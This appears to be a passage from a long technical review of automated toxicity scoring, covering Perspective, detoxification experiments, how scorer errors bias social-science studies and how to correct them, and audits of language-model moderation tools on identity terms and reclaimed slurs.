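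new probability ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α.

The team set α to 2, so if the anti-expert assigns a word twice the probability that the expert does, the word keeps only a quarter of its weight. Perspective graded the results but had no part in this training. It wasn't an entirely independent grader, though, because its models were trained on comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw in much the same way as this training data.

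One of the methods that Liu and colleagues used for comparison does fit the definition. They gave GPT-2 further training on the 2% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. On non-toxic prompts, Perspective gave these results:

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% |
| Further training on text selected by Perspective | 36.0% |
| GeDi | 21.7% |
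| DExperts | 12.8% |

The method trained using Perspective did worse than two methods trained without it. Any advantage from using Perspective for both training and grading was therefore smaller than the differences between the methods.

Liu and colleagues also showed crowdworkers 960 pairs of continuations. In comparisons with each alternative, the workers rated DExperts less toxic more often than they rated it more toxic, though its lead over GPT-2 was only about 10%. This lead isn't directly comparable to the fall from 52.0% to 12.8%, which measures how often a prompt produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every prompt were equally risky, the 52.0% rate would mean that only about 3% of GPT-2's individual continuations scored as toxic. In most pairs, then, neither text would be toxic and the workers would have little to choose between.

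The human checks in these experiments varied a good deal.

| Experiment | Source of the toxicity labels or filter | Automatic grader | Human check of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | 100 texts by unmodified GPT-2, with 80% agreement |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Perspective | 960 pairs, same direction as Perspective |
| Welbl and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | 300 texts per setting, same direction on average but many false alarms |
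| Xu and colleagues | People | Perplexity on real text | 100 prompts, less toxic but lower quality |
| Longpre and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | None |

In all three experiments where people judged the modified models, their judgments confirmed that toxicity had fallen, so the improvements weren't just a product of using the same scorer to filter and grade. People's judgments differed from the scores on which outputs were toxic and whether one dialect led to more toxicity than another. A developer therefore has more reason to trust an overall decline than a comparison between groups or a tiny difference between two heavily filtered models.

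When the same scorer filters a model's training data and grades its output, the test is probably worst at finding what the scorer misses, such as most of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. If the threshold is also the same, the scorer would leave most such sentences in the training data and miss most of them in the model's output. The human raters might not have caught them either, because Welbl and colleagues asked about rude and disrespectful language but not about stereotypes.

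### Filtering and toxic data since 2025

Developers rarely explain how they filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data. Four of the model families they listed used a toxicity classifier, including Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The reports on ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering for harm. The survey found that developers had shifted their attention from filtering training data to reducing harm afterwards. It covers models released up to about the end of 2024, so practice may have changed since.

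It is unclear how many released models were trained on data filtered by Perspective. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that Google's Gemini and DeepMind's Gopher used Perspective in training, but Longpre and colleagues list Gopher as using SafeSearch, a different Google filter.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of web pages, about 100,000 pages each, and counted how many mentions of real people each filter would remove.

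| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Perspective removed very little and treated the groups almost equally. This is the best evidence that a filter with a high threshold does limited harm, at least to named people. The study didn't test dialect or words such as "gay", on which Perspective is known to make errors. The classifier in the second row comes from Dolma, the open dataset used to train OLMo, so Jigsaw's labels can affect training data even when the developer doesn't use Perspective.

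A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at identity terms but did not test Perspective. It compared four filters, including Dolma's classifier and the list of sexual words, on sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Both rates would be much lower on ordinary text, because the comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged. The paper concludes that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but a list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often than those mentioning cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%).

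Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences from this collection and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on typical text could be quite different.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) questions whether developers should remove toxic text from training data. It trained models on increasing shares of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, then steered them away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations as they generated text. In one condition, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text. In another, it first fell and then rose, so a moderate amount of toxic data made the model easier to steer. The proposed explanation is that a model with a clearer internal concept of toxicity gives the steering method a better target, which would also fit Longpre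 and colleagues' finding that heavy filtering weakens a model's ability to recognize toxicity.

Steering also raises the problem of circular evaluation. *UniDetox* (2025) still used DExperts as a standard baseline, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) goes further by using the toxicity score itself as the target. Its method estimates how small changes to the model's numerical representation of the input would change the output's score, then shifts the representation in the direction that lowers the score. If a developer then graded the result with the same scorer, a low score would show that the search had worked, but not that people would find the text less toxic.

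## What scoring errors do to research on online speech

Social scientists who use Perspective usually make claims about people, for instance that one group posts more abuse than another or that politicians have become less civil. They can read only a small fraction of the texts, so the scorer's mistakes affect these claims.

### How errors create a difference between groups

Suppose a researcher reports the share of a group's posts that score above a threshold. That share includes the toxic posts the scorer caught and the harmless ones it wrongly flagged:

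observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate.

Suppose 5% of the posts in each of two groups are toxic. The scorer misses 20% of the toxic posts in each group, but it flags 2% of the first group's harmless posts and 6% of the second's.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts caught, as a share of all posts | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmless posts flagged, as a share of all posts | 1.9% | 5.7% |
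| Observed rate | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The second group appears 64% more toxic entirely because of the scorer's errors. Collecting more posts would give the researcher the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

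For the first group this gives (0.059 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 5%, and for the second (0.097 − 0.06) / 0.74 = 5%.

The correction works only if the researcher uses each group's own error rates. If the researcher instead tests the scorer on a mixture of both groups and applies the average false positive rate of 4% to both, the corrected rates are 2.5% and 7.5%. The second group now looks three times as toxic as the first, so the correction has made the error worse.

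The error rates must also be precise. If the researcher estimates the 2% from 500 harmless posts, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. That alone puts the first group's true rate between about 3.5% and 6.4%. Borrowing a rate from someone else's test is riskier, since Perspective's false positive rate in the five-service audit ranged from 1.2% to 42.3% depending on the dataset. If the borrowed rate is higher than the observed rate, the corrected toxicity rate is negative. And if the scorer flags toxic and harmless posts equally often, as Twitch's filters did on DynaHate, the correction's denominator is zero and no correction can recover the true rate.

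Many studies use toxicity scores to compare groups. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective on posts from X during the 2024 US presidential election to study whether partisans are hostile mainly among themselves or towards the other side. If posts aimed at opponents name social groups more often, their false positive rate could be higher, and some of the measured hostility would be scoring error.

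### Errors inside a regression

Researchers also put toxicity labels into regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others. In the simplest case, classification errors can only weaken the relationships found this way, and many people believe this is true in general. Suppose toxic comments get ten more replies than harmless ones on average, and the scorer's errors are unrelated to the number of replies. On the website in the earlier example, 58% of flagged comments and 1% of unflagged comments are toxic, so flagged comments get an average of 10 × (0.58 − 0.01) = 5.7 more replies than unflagged ones, which is a smaller difference in the same direction.

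TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that this reassuring rule fails when the errors depend on other variables, when the regression has several explanatory variables, or when it isn't linear. They took 448,000 comments from Civil Comments that people had labelled for toxicity and identity, such as race or ethnicity, and scored them with Perspective in November 2022. Perspective's labels matched the human majority 92% of the time. But it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when the comments involved racial or ethnic identity, with a correlation of 0.12 between the errors and identity.

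They ran each of two regressions twice, once with the human labels and once with Perspective's. The first used a comment's likes and toxicity to predict whether it involved identity. With Perspective's labels, likes seemed to be linked to identity only through toxicity, so a researcher could have wrongly rejected a direct link. The second used likes and identity to predict toxicity. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with the human labels.

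The invented effect was small, and it reached statistical significance partly because the dataset was so large. But Perspective does best on Civil Comments, so its errors on other datasets could easily be worse.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues then simulated studies in which they knew the right answer. The simulated classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate. Each study had 1,000 to 10,000 texts, and people had labelled 100 to 400 of them.

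| What the classifier measures | Are its errors related to other variables? | Result of ignoring the errors | Corrections that recovered the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanatory variable | No | Far too small | Maximum likelihood adjustment, calibration, multiple imputation |
| An explanatory variable | Yes | Wrong direction | Maximum likelihood adjustment, multiple imputation |
| The outcome | No | Biased | Maximum likelihood adjustment |
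| The outcome | Yes | Severely biased | Maximum likelihood adjustment |

Calibration replaces the classifier's label with a better estimate based on the hand-labelled texts. Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels many times with plausible values and pools the results. A fourth correction, which used only summary error rates like those in the formula above, didn't reliably recover the true effect in any of the simulations.

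In the last row, the correlation between the errors and an explanatory variable was 0.1, about the same as Perspective's correlation with identity. Perspective was far more accurate overall than the simulated classifier, so its bias may be less severe, but even a correlation that looks negligible can distort a study's results.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine-learning classifiers on text. Of these, 85% reported the classifier's accuracy, but only 19% mentioned that its errors could affect the results, and only one study corrected for them. Nobody has redone a large number of studies with such corrections, so it is unknown how many published findings would change.

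### Correcting with a hand-labelled sample

All the successful corrections need people to label a random sample of the study's own texts. Maximum likelihood adjustment, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues developed, uses the human label where there is one. For every other text it considers both possibilities, toxic and harmless, and weights them by how likely they are. When toxicity is an explanatory variable, the probability of seeing outcome Y together with scorer label W is

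P(Y, W) = Σₓ P(Y | x) × P(W | Y, x) × P(x),

where x is the true label. The middle term describes the scorer's errors. Because it includes Y, the errors are allowed to depend on the outcome, which is exactly what makes other corrections fail. On the Perspective example, the method worked with 10,000 randomly chosen human labels.

The correction requires the researcher to describe the scorer's errors correctly. It becomes less effective if the errors depend on something that description leaves out, such as dialect. It also assumes that the human labels are right.

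Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces, avoids having to describe the errors. The researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to go to a human labeller, uses the scorer to predict every text's label, and then calculates

corrected label = prediction + (R / p) × (human label − prediction),

where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and p is the text's chance of being chosen. If p is 1%, a text with a prediction of 0.1 that a person calls toxic gets a corrected label of 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 90.1. That is absurd for a single text, but each labelled text stands in for 99 unlabelled ones, and on average the corrections cancel the errors. This holds however bad the predictions are, because the researcher set p and therefore knows it.

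Suppose the second group above wrote 100,000 posts, and people label a random 1,000 of them. They should find about 50 toxic posts in that sample, while the scorer flagged 97. Subtracting the difference of 4.7 percentage points from the 9.7% that the scorer flagged across all the posts gives the correct rate of 5%.

| Method for the second group | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
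| Human labels alone | ±1.4 |
| Scorer's flags taken at face value, then corrected | ±1.6 |
| Scorer's flags converted to probabilities, then corrected | ±1.1 |

Treating the scorer's flags as correct is worse than ignoring the scorer. In design-based supervised learning, the researcher first uses the human labels to estimate how often flagged posts are toxic. Here only 41% are, so the prediction for a flagged post is 0.41 instead of 1. The scorer then adds about as much precision as 420 more human labels would, which is useful but perhaps less than a researcher with 100,000 scored posts might expect.

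*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* tested the method on 18 classification tasks, using labels from language models rather than a toxicity scorer. The method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The paper's version covers only classifiers that measure the outcome and requires the researcher to have all the texts at the start.

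TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend labelling some texts by hand before using a classifier. If those labels are enough to answer the research question, the researcher doesn't need the classifier.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A scorer that predicts toxicity perfectly can still mislead a researcher who is studying something else. Political scientists often study incivility, which can include polite attacks on an opponent's right to take part in politics. Hartmann and colleagues report that Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin (2025) compared Perspective scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress and found an F1 score of 0.33 at the best possible threshold.

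F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the scorer flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1. A score of 0.33 means the scorer makes about four mistakes, counting both wrong flags and misses, for every uncivil tweet it correctly flags.

F1 also depends on how common incivility is. With the same error rates, the scorer in the website example has an F1 of 0.68 when 5% of comments are toxic, but 0.34 when 1% are. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.33. The result is still a good reason not to treat individual flags as incivility, but on its own it can't show how much of the problem comes from a mismatch between the concepts.

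*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested Perspective on American news programmes and concluded that toxicity models were inadequate for measuring incivility there. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the study used 51 transcripts from *PBS NewsHour*, *The Rachel Maddow Show* and *Hannity*. Annotators rated passages on scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated, and Perspective was too insensitive to distinguish the lower levels of incivility. Television presenters can be hostile without using the language of comment sections.

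In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues applied what they called a validated classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found that incivility had risen by 23% in a decade. The finding was widely reported, including in the Los Angeles Times' *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022), which said that political discourse on Twitter "really has grown meaner". Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure a different concept without acknowledging the mismatch.

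A measured trend can be real even if the scorer has a poor F1 on individual tweets. If the error rates stay constant, the measured trend has the right direction but may understate the change. In the first group above, a 23% rise in the observed rate would then mean true toxicity had risen by 35%. But the observed rate would also rise by 23% with no change in toxicity if the false positive rate rose from 2% to 3.4%, perhaps because politicians had begun to tweet more about racism or violence. To find out which happened, researchers would need tweets from both ends of the decade that humans had labeled for incivility.

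Some researchers narrow the gap by changing what they measure. Motte studied congressional tweets from June 2017 to December 2022 using both Perspective and a language model given a purpose-written definition of political toxicity. Agreement between the two is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (Zhang, Amsler and colleagues, 2025) splits incivility into impoliteness, violent rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions, and measures all four in about 5 million tweets by 2,307 political influencers during Brazil's 2022 election. A polite call for a military coup belongs in the last category, but its wording gives a toxicity scorer little to detect.

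The corrections described above can also fix this kind of error if the people labelling the sample judge the concept being studied. If they follow Jigsaw's definition, the researcher gets a very good estimate of toxicity but still knows little about incivility. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026) uses a survey experiment to argue that incivility exists only as a perception that depends on the observer and the context. On that view, no label is simply true, and a study should state whose perceptions it is estimating.

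### A study of 500 million comments

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, published in *Nature* by Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), is one of the most prominent studies to rely on Perspective. The researchers scored about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, from the early discussion network Usenet to YouTube, and counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. Longer conversations had a larger share of toxic comments in nearly every dataset. Within a conversation, toxicity stayed roughly level from start to finish, and people took part in toxic and non-toxic conversations in much the same way.

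The team checked these results more thoroughly than most. On 100,000 comments from each dataset, Perspective's labels generally agreed with those of Detoxify and IMSyPP, a classifier from a European project on hate speech. The team also repeated the main analyses on another dataset with all three classifiers and got very similar results. Detoxify's agreement is weak support because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. IMSyPP is more independent, but it handles only English and Italian.

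They chose a threshold of 0.6 because an earlier study had used it, and because it would mean that six out of ten readers found a comment toxic. A rerun at 0.5 gave consistent results. Jigsaw suggested 0.7 and 0.9 for social scientists, so a higher threshold would have been a more useful test.

In another check, they shuffled the toxicity labels among the comments, and the link between toxicity and conversation length almost always disappeared. This rules out chance as the explanation but not scorer error, because shuffling reassigns the wrong labels along with the right ones.

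Researchers studying Usenet considered whether Perspective might misread language from the 1990s. To simulate toxic messages that it missed, they assumed every toxic label was correct, changed a random share of the non-toxic labels to toxic, and recalculated the trend. The trend was sensitive to small error rates in only one of the four Usenet datasets. The simulation does not cover non-toxic messages wrongly labeled toxic, or errors that are more common in some conversations than in others.

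None of the checks described in the article compares the scores with human labels, which leaves open another explanation for the main result. Long conversations may be about more divisive subjects and so mention social groups more often. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic in both short and long conversations, but 5% of the harmless comments in short conversations name a group, compared with 30% in long ones. With the false positive rates from the website example (12% for comments that name a group and 3% for the rest), the observed toxicity rate would be 7.3% in short conversations and 9.4% in long ones. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Avalle and colleagues' own explanation, that disagreement makes people hostile, is plausible. A few thousand human labels, split between short and long conversations, could test both explanations.

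The finding that toxicity stays level within a conversation is more reliable, since the subject and participants change less within a thread than between threads. The finding that toxicity doesn't affect participation is harder to judge. Random errors tend to weaken relationships, so a noisy scorer can hide a real effect. Avalle and colleagues also point out that they couldn't observe people who read a toxic conversation and decided not to join it.

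### When a noisy scorer is good enough

A large difference in measured toxicity can be informative even if the scorer makes many errors. In Avalle and colleagues' data, Perspective flagged 19% of comments in the news section of Voat, a site with little moderation, and 1% on Reddit's science forum. If the two were equally toxic and Perspective missed 20% of toxic comments on both, it would have had to wrongly flag about 18% of Voat's harmless comments and at most 1% of Reddit's. That is possible but much less likely than Voat being more toxic. Researchers would need human labels to be as confident about a difference between 6% and 8%, or about a comparison across languages, because Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for German were inflated.

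Averaging many posts by the same person reduces random error. In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020) asked people how often they were uncivil in political discussions online. Those who admitted to more incivility also tended to write posts that Perspective scored as uncivil. The team included Lucas Dixon of Jigsaw, but the self-reports didn't come from the scorer, so they are useful outside evidence. This correlation supports roughly ranking people by incivility, but the ranking is still unfair to someone whose dialect raises all of their scores, because averaging doesn't remove that error.

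Randomised experiments also give some protection, because assigning people to two groups at random should make dialects, topics and the scorer's errors about equally common in both. The protection fails if the treatment changes how people write. In a test of warnings for commenters, people who respond by putting full stops inside a swear word could get lower scores without being any more polite.

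## Tests of the language models that are replacing Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Users who still need automatic toxicity judgments will have to find another scorer, and Jigsaw isn't helping them move. Some candidates are classifiers much like Perspective, and others are language models that judge a text using a policy prompt, which is a content policy written in ordinary language.

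### What the operator controls

The candidates leave different decisions to the operator.

| Replacement | What it treats as a violation | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Whatever resembles the comments that Jigsaw's raters called toxic | When the operator installs a new version |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's own categories, such as hate, harassment and self-harm | When OpenAI updates it, unless the operator asks for a dated version |
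| Llama Guard 3 | 14 standard categories of hazard | When the operator installs a new version |
| ShieldGemma | A policy text that the operator can edit | When the operator installs a new version |
| General model with a policy prompt | A policy that the operator writes | When its host updates it |

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, language models trained to detect text that breaks a content policy. Both are open-weight, so an operator can download them and run the same version for years. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a category. ShieldGemma returns a probability, calculated from how likely the model is to output "Yes" versus "No" to the question of whether the text breaks the policy.

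Operators using OpenAI's endpoint can set a threshold for each category but can't rewrite the categories. The name "omni-moderation-latest" points to the newest version, while a dated name keeps the version fixed, which Perspective never allowed. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used the version dated 26 September 2024, so other researchers can repeat its measurements for as long as OpenAI keeps that version running. That may not be long, since OpenAI has already deprecated the endpoint's previous model.

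A general model gives the operator the most freedom. Discourse staff say the company's AI feature, "Triage by Persona", can do everything the Perspective plugin did and also adapt to each community. But if another company hosts the model, it can suddenly start applying the same policy differently, as GPT-4.1's changing refusals showed in 2025.

### Old and new scorers on the same texts

Becker and colleagues repeated an earlier study that tested scorers on about 7,800 texts. Six language models had written the texts about 34 social groups, and people had labelled each text as hateful or not. For each scorer, the team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same texts, which inflates all the scorers' results. They also prompted GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, to label the texts. The error rates below are calculated from the team's published figures.

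| System | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify ("unbiased" version) | 8% | 30% | 0.81 |
| Perspective | 13% | 23% | 0.82 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 15% | 16% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 8% | 18% | 0.87 |

GPT-5-mini missed less hate than Perspective and wrongly flagged less harmless text, even though nobody had tuned a threshold for it. Detoxify caught as much hate but wrongly flagged far more harmless text, which fits Discourse's complaint that Detoxify was too strict for lenient communities.

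The ranking may not hold for human-written text. On one set of posts by people, Detoxify's F1 was 0.59, ahead of OpenAI's endpoint at 0.52 and Perspective at 0.48. Becker and colleagues didn't report a result for GPT-5-mini on those posts. On the machine-written texts, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.96 for those about Christians but only about 0.75 for those about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. F1 depends partly on how much of the text about each group is hateful, so the gap in error rates could be smaller than it looks.

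The earlier problem with the word "gay" also reappeared. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. The team reports similar trouble with all but one of the other scorers, which would include Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint. The 595 flags probably come from the human-written posts. They can't all be on machine-written texts, because even the team's enlarged collection had only 486 per group before they discarded refusals.

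The problem didn't appear when the team reran the test on the original study's results, so they blame their choice of thresholds. If they are right, changing the threshold can remove the bias from a count of wrong flags while leaving the scores as skewed as before.

### Whose harmless speech gets flagged

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at wrong flags. They tested Perspective, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general model Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic supplies. For each of nine social groups, they calculated

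speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / overall false positive rate.

A value of 1 means that harmless texts about the group are wrongly flagged no more often than other harmless texts. In the earlier website example, the scorer wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments that name a group and about 3.5% of all harmless comments, so the value is about 3.5. Perspective and Google's service return scores instead of flags, so the team compared their median scores on harmless texts.

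The test used about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 24,000 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. Because labelling so many summaries by hand would have been expensive, the team treated a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13, the television equivalent, or milder. This works for a study of wrong flags, which needs only texts known to be harmless.

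Every service treated at least one group worse than average. Perspective's highest value was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people. The other services' highest values for short texts were 2.19 for OpenAI's flags (non-Christian religions), 2.33 for Llama Guard (white people) and 1.97 for Claude (white people). Perspective appears to be the fairest of the four, but medians and flags aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's endpoint returns both scores and flags, and its highest value was 3.26 when the team used the scores.

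Proebsting and colleagues put Claude's overall false positive rate on the short texts at 60%, but 1.97 times that would be 118%, above the maximum of 100%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the team calculated them over different sets of texts.

Some of the short texts were Jigsaw's template sentences, in which only the group's name changes, so they show how much of the problem comes from the name.

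| Group named | Perspective | OpenAI's endpoint (flags) | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT people | 3.60 | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Straight people | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Disabled people | 2.92 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Non-white people | 0.67 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| White people | 1.29 | 0 | 1.15 | 5.15 |

Llama Guard and Claude did not show the old bias against words such as "gay", but Claude flagged harmless sentences about white people far too often. OpenAI's endpoint still had the bias. Its results of zero for other groups are weak evidence of fairness, because OpenAI had trained it on similar template sentences, and a fix aimed at templates can fail on ordinary text.

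Llama Guard also did worse on other texts than its results on the templates suggest. The team ran a regression on all the harmless texts, controlling for length, slurs, mentions of other groups and whether the text came from the newer datasets. A mention of LGBT people doubled the odds that Llama Guard would wrongly flag a text. A mention of a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by 5.4 for Llama Guard, 3.8 for Claude and 3.1 for OpenAI's endpoint. Perhaps Llama Guard reacts more to the subjects people discuss alongside a group's name than to the name itself.

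The language models differed from Perspective more in the type of text they wrongly flagged than in the amount of bias. The team read 50 of each service's wrong flags, or highest-scoring harmless texts, from the short texts. Politics came up in 42 of the 50 for OpenAI's endpoint, 35 for Claude and 26 for Llama Guard, but only 6 for Perspective, which mostly reacted to crude language. A site that switches from Perspective to one of these models may therefore lose fewer posts with friendly swearing but more political arguments.

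The stated reasons for wrong flags often matched stereotypes. The services tended to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Perspective's single toxicity score would not have shown these differences.

Many of the longer texts that were wrongly flagged had violent plots. Some of these flags may be correct under the service's own policy, since Llama Guard and OpenAI's endpoint have categories for violence and a PG-13 film can contain a shooting. A news site or a film forum would still want to keep such texts. Llama Guard's errors are harder to excuse, because the team read 50 of them and found no violence, sex, politics or other likely cause in 34.

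### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs were one of Perspective's weakest areas in HateCheck. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested whether newer models handle them better. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. Nearly all came from Twitter or DynaHate. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post, and majorities considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

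Four of the models were built for moderation: OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The other four were general models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.7, served as a baseline.

The audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the model and the community majority agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if the model assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Over all three slurs, the models' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30.

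WildGuard was one of the worst. It flagged every reclaimed use, and its accuracy was only 37%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 288 of the 300 posts and that the 12 it let through were all derogatory. Chance agreement would be about 42%, so its kappa was about (0.37 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or −0.08. But the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard to judge requests that people send to chatbots, not social media posts. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on a comment section, but it provides little evidence of how well WildGuard judges chatbot requests.

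Llama Guard's errors are harder to justify because its hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for a personal characteristic, which a reclaimed slur normally doesn't do. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of the slurs for Black people and gay men at high rates, and it assigned much the same categories to reclaimed and derogatory posts.

All the models did worst on the slur against Black people. Nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so most of these results are probably consistent with chance agreement and don't show that the models had the meaning backwards. They are still bad enough that a site shouldn't let such a model decide these cases alone.

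Some of the disagreement may arise because the community members assumed that each post's author belonged to their community. The basic prompt for the general models left this out, and Llama Guard and WildGuard received only the post. Without information about the author, it might have been reasonable to label an ambiguous post derogatory. Most moderation pipelines have the same problem, because they send the scorer a text without information about its author.

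The audit's results for OpenAI's endpoint are hard to interpret because the paper describes the endpoint inconsistently. In one place it returns continuous scores, as the public service does, and elsewhere it is a model that follows a prompt and explains its decisions in writing. The paper attributes this to an "integrated configuration" that it doesn't explain, so GPT-4o may have written the explanations. The scores are easier to trust. Many reclaimed posts scored high for harassment or hate, while many derogatory uses of the slur against women scored near zero for hate.

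The tested models date from about 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. There appears to be no comparable test of the newest models on reclaimed slurs, so an operator can't assume to know whether they have the same weakness.

### What changing the policy does

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to come with an exact statement of what it measures and for whom that definition holds. A policy prompt makes this easy, because the operator can publish the rules the model receives. Chance and Chang tested whether better rules produce better decisions.

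The auditors added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which they report as the largest overall improvement in the audit. But the average probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, by 0.06 and 0.13 respectively.

F1 can rise this much without any improvement in judgment. Suppose a model ignores the text and lets through a random share q of the posts. When 59% of the posts are reclaimed, its F1 is

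2 × 0.59 × q / (0.59 + q).

A model that guesses at random gets an F1 score of 0.45 if it lets through 37% of the posts, 0.64 if it lets through 70%, and 0.74 if it lets through all of them. ShieldGemma wasn't necessarily guessing, but an operator who saw only the two F1 scores couldn't tell whether the higher-scoring model was better at recognizing toxic posts or just let more posts through.

Chance and Chang conclude that the new sentence made ShieldGemma more lenient without helping it distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. This seems right for two of the slurs. Scores for the slur against Black people fell by 0.15 in reclaimed posts and 0.13 in derogatory ones, and scores for the slur against women fell slightly more in derogatory posts. The slur against gay men therefore probably accounts for most of the overall difference between 0.13 and 0.06, so the sentence may have helped ShieldGemma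 distinguish the two uses of that slur.

The general models got a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community, so the definitions may not account for all of the improvement. A fairer test would have included that assumption in both prompts.

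The definitions changed the models' explanations more clearly than their decisions. The models cited features of the post, such as emojis, hashtags or an affectionate tone, when they had no definitions, but repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", when they did, whichever verdict they gave. A moderator may take such repetition as evidence that the model applied the policy carefully, but it mostly shows that the model can paraphrase the policy.

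The audit also asked models why the slur appeared, with eight options that included quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech. Even with definitions of all eight, GPT-4o chose the same option as the community members for only 40% of posts and Gemma 2 for 41%. More detailed rules can make a weak model worse. When the definitions were added, WildLlama's agreement with the community members fell from 28% to 5%, because it began choosing the same three options for nearly every post.

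These results suggest that models of that generation often couldn't tell a slur in a quotation or a reply from one used as an insult, the distinction counter-speech depends on. Still, in the earlier test of expert replies to hate, GPT-4 wrongly flagged less of the counter-speech than Perspective's toxicity score did.

Chance and Chang also argue that operators can't steer Llama Guard, because its rules aren't part of the prompt. But Llama Guard does take a prompt, as Proebsting and colleagues note, and an operator could try editing the category descriptions in it. The audit used the standard categories, so it doesn't show what effect such edits would have.

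### Hate presented as a reasonable argument

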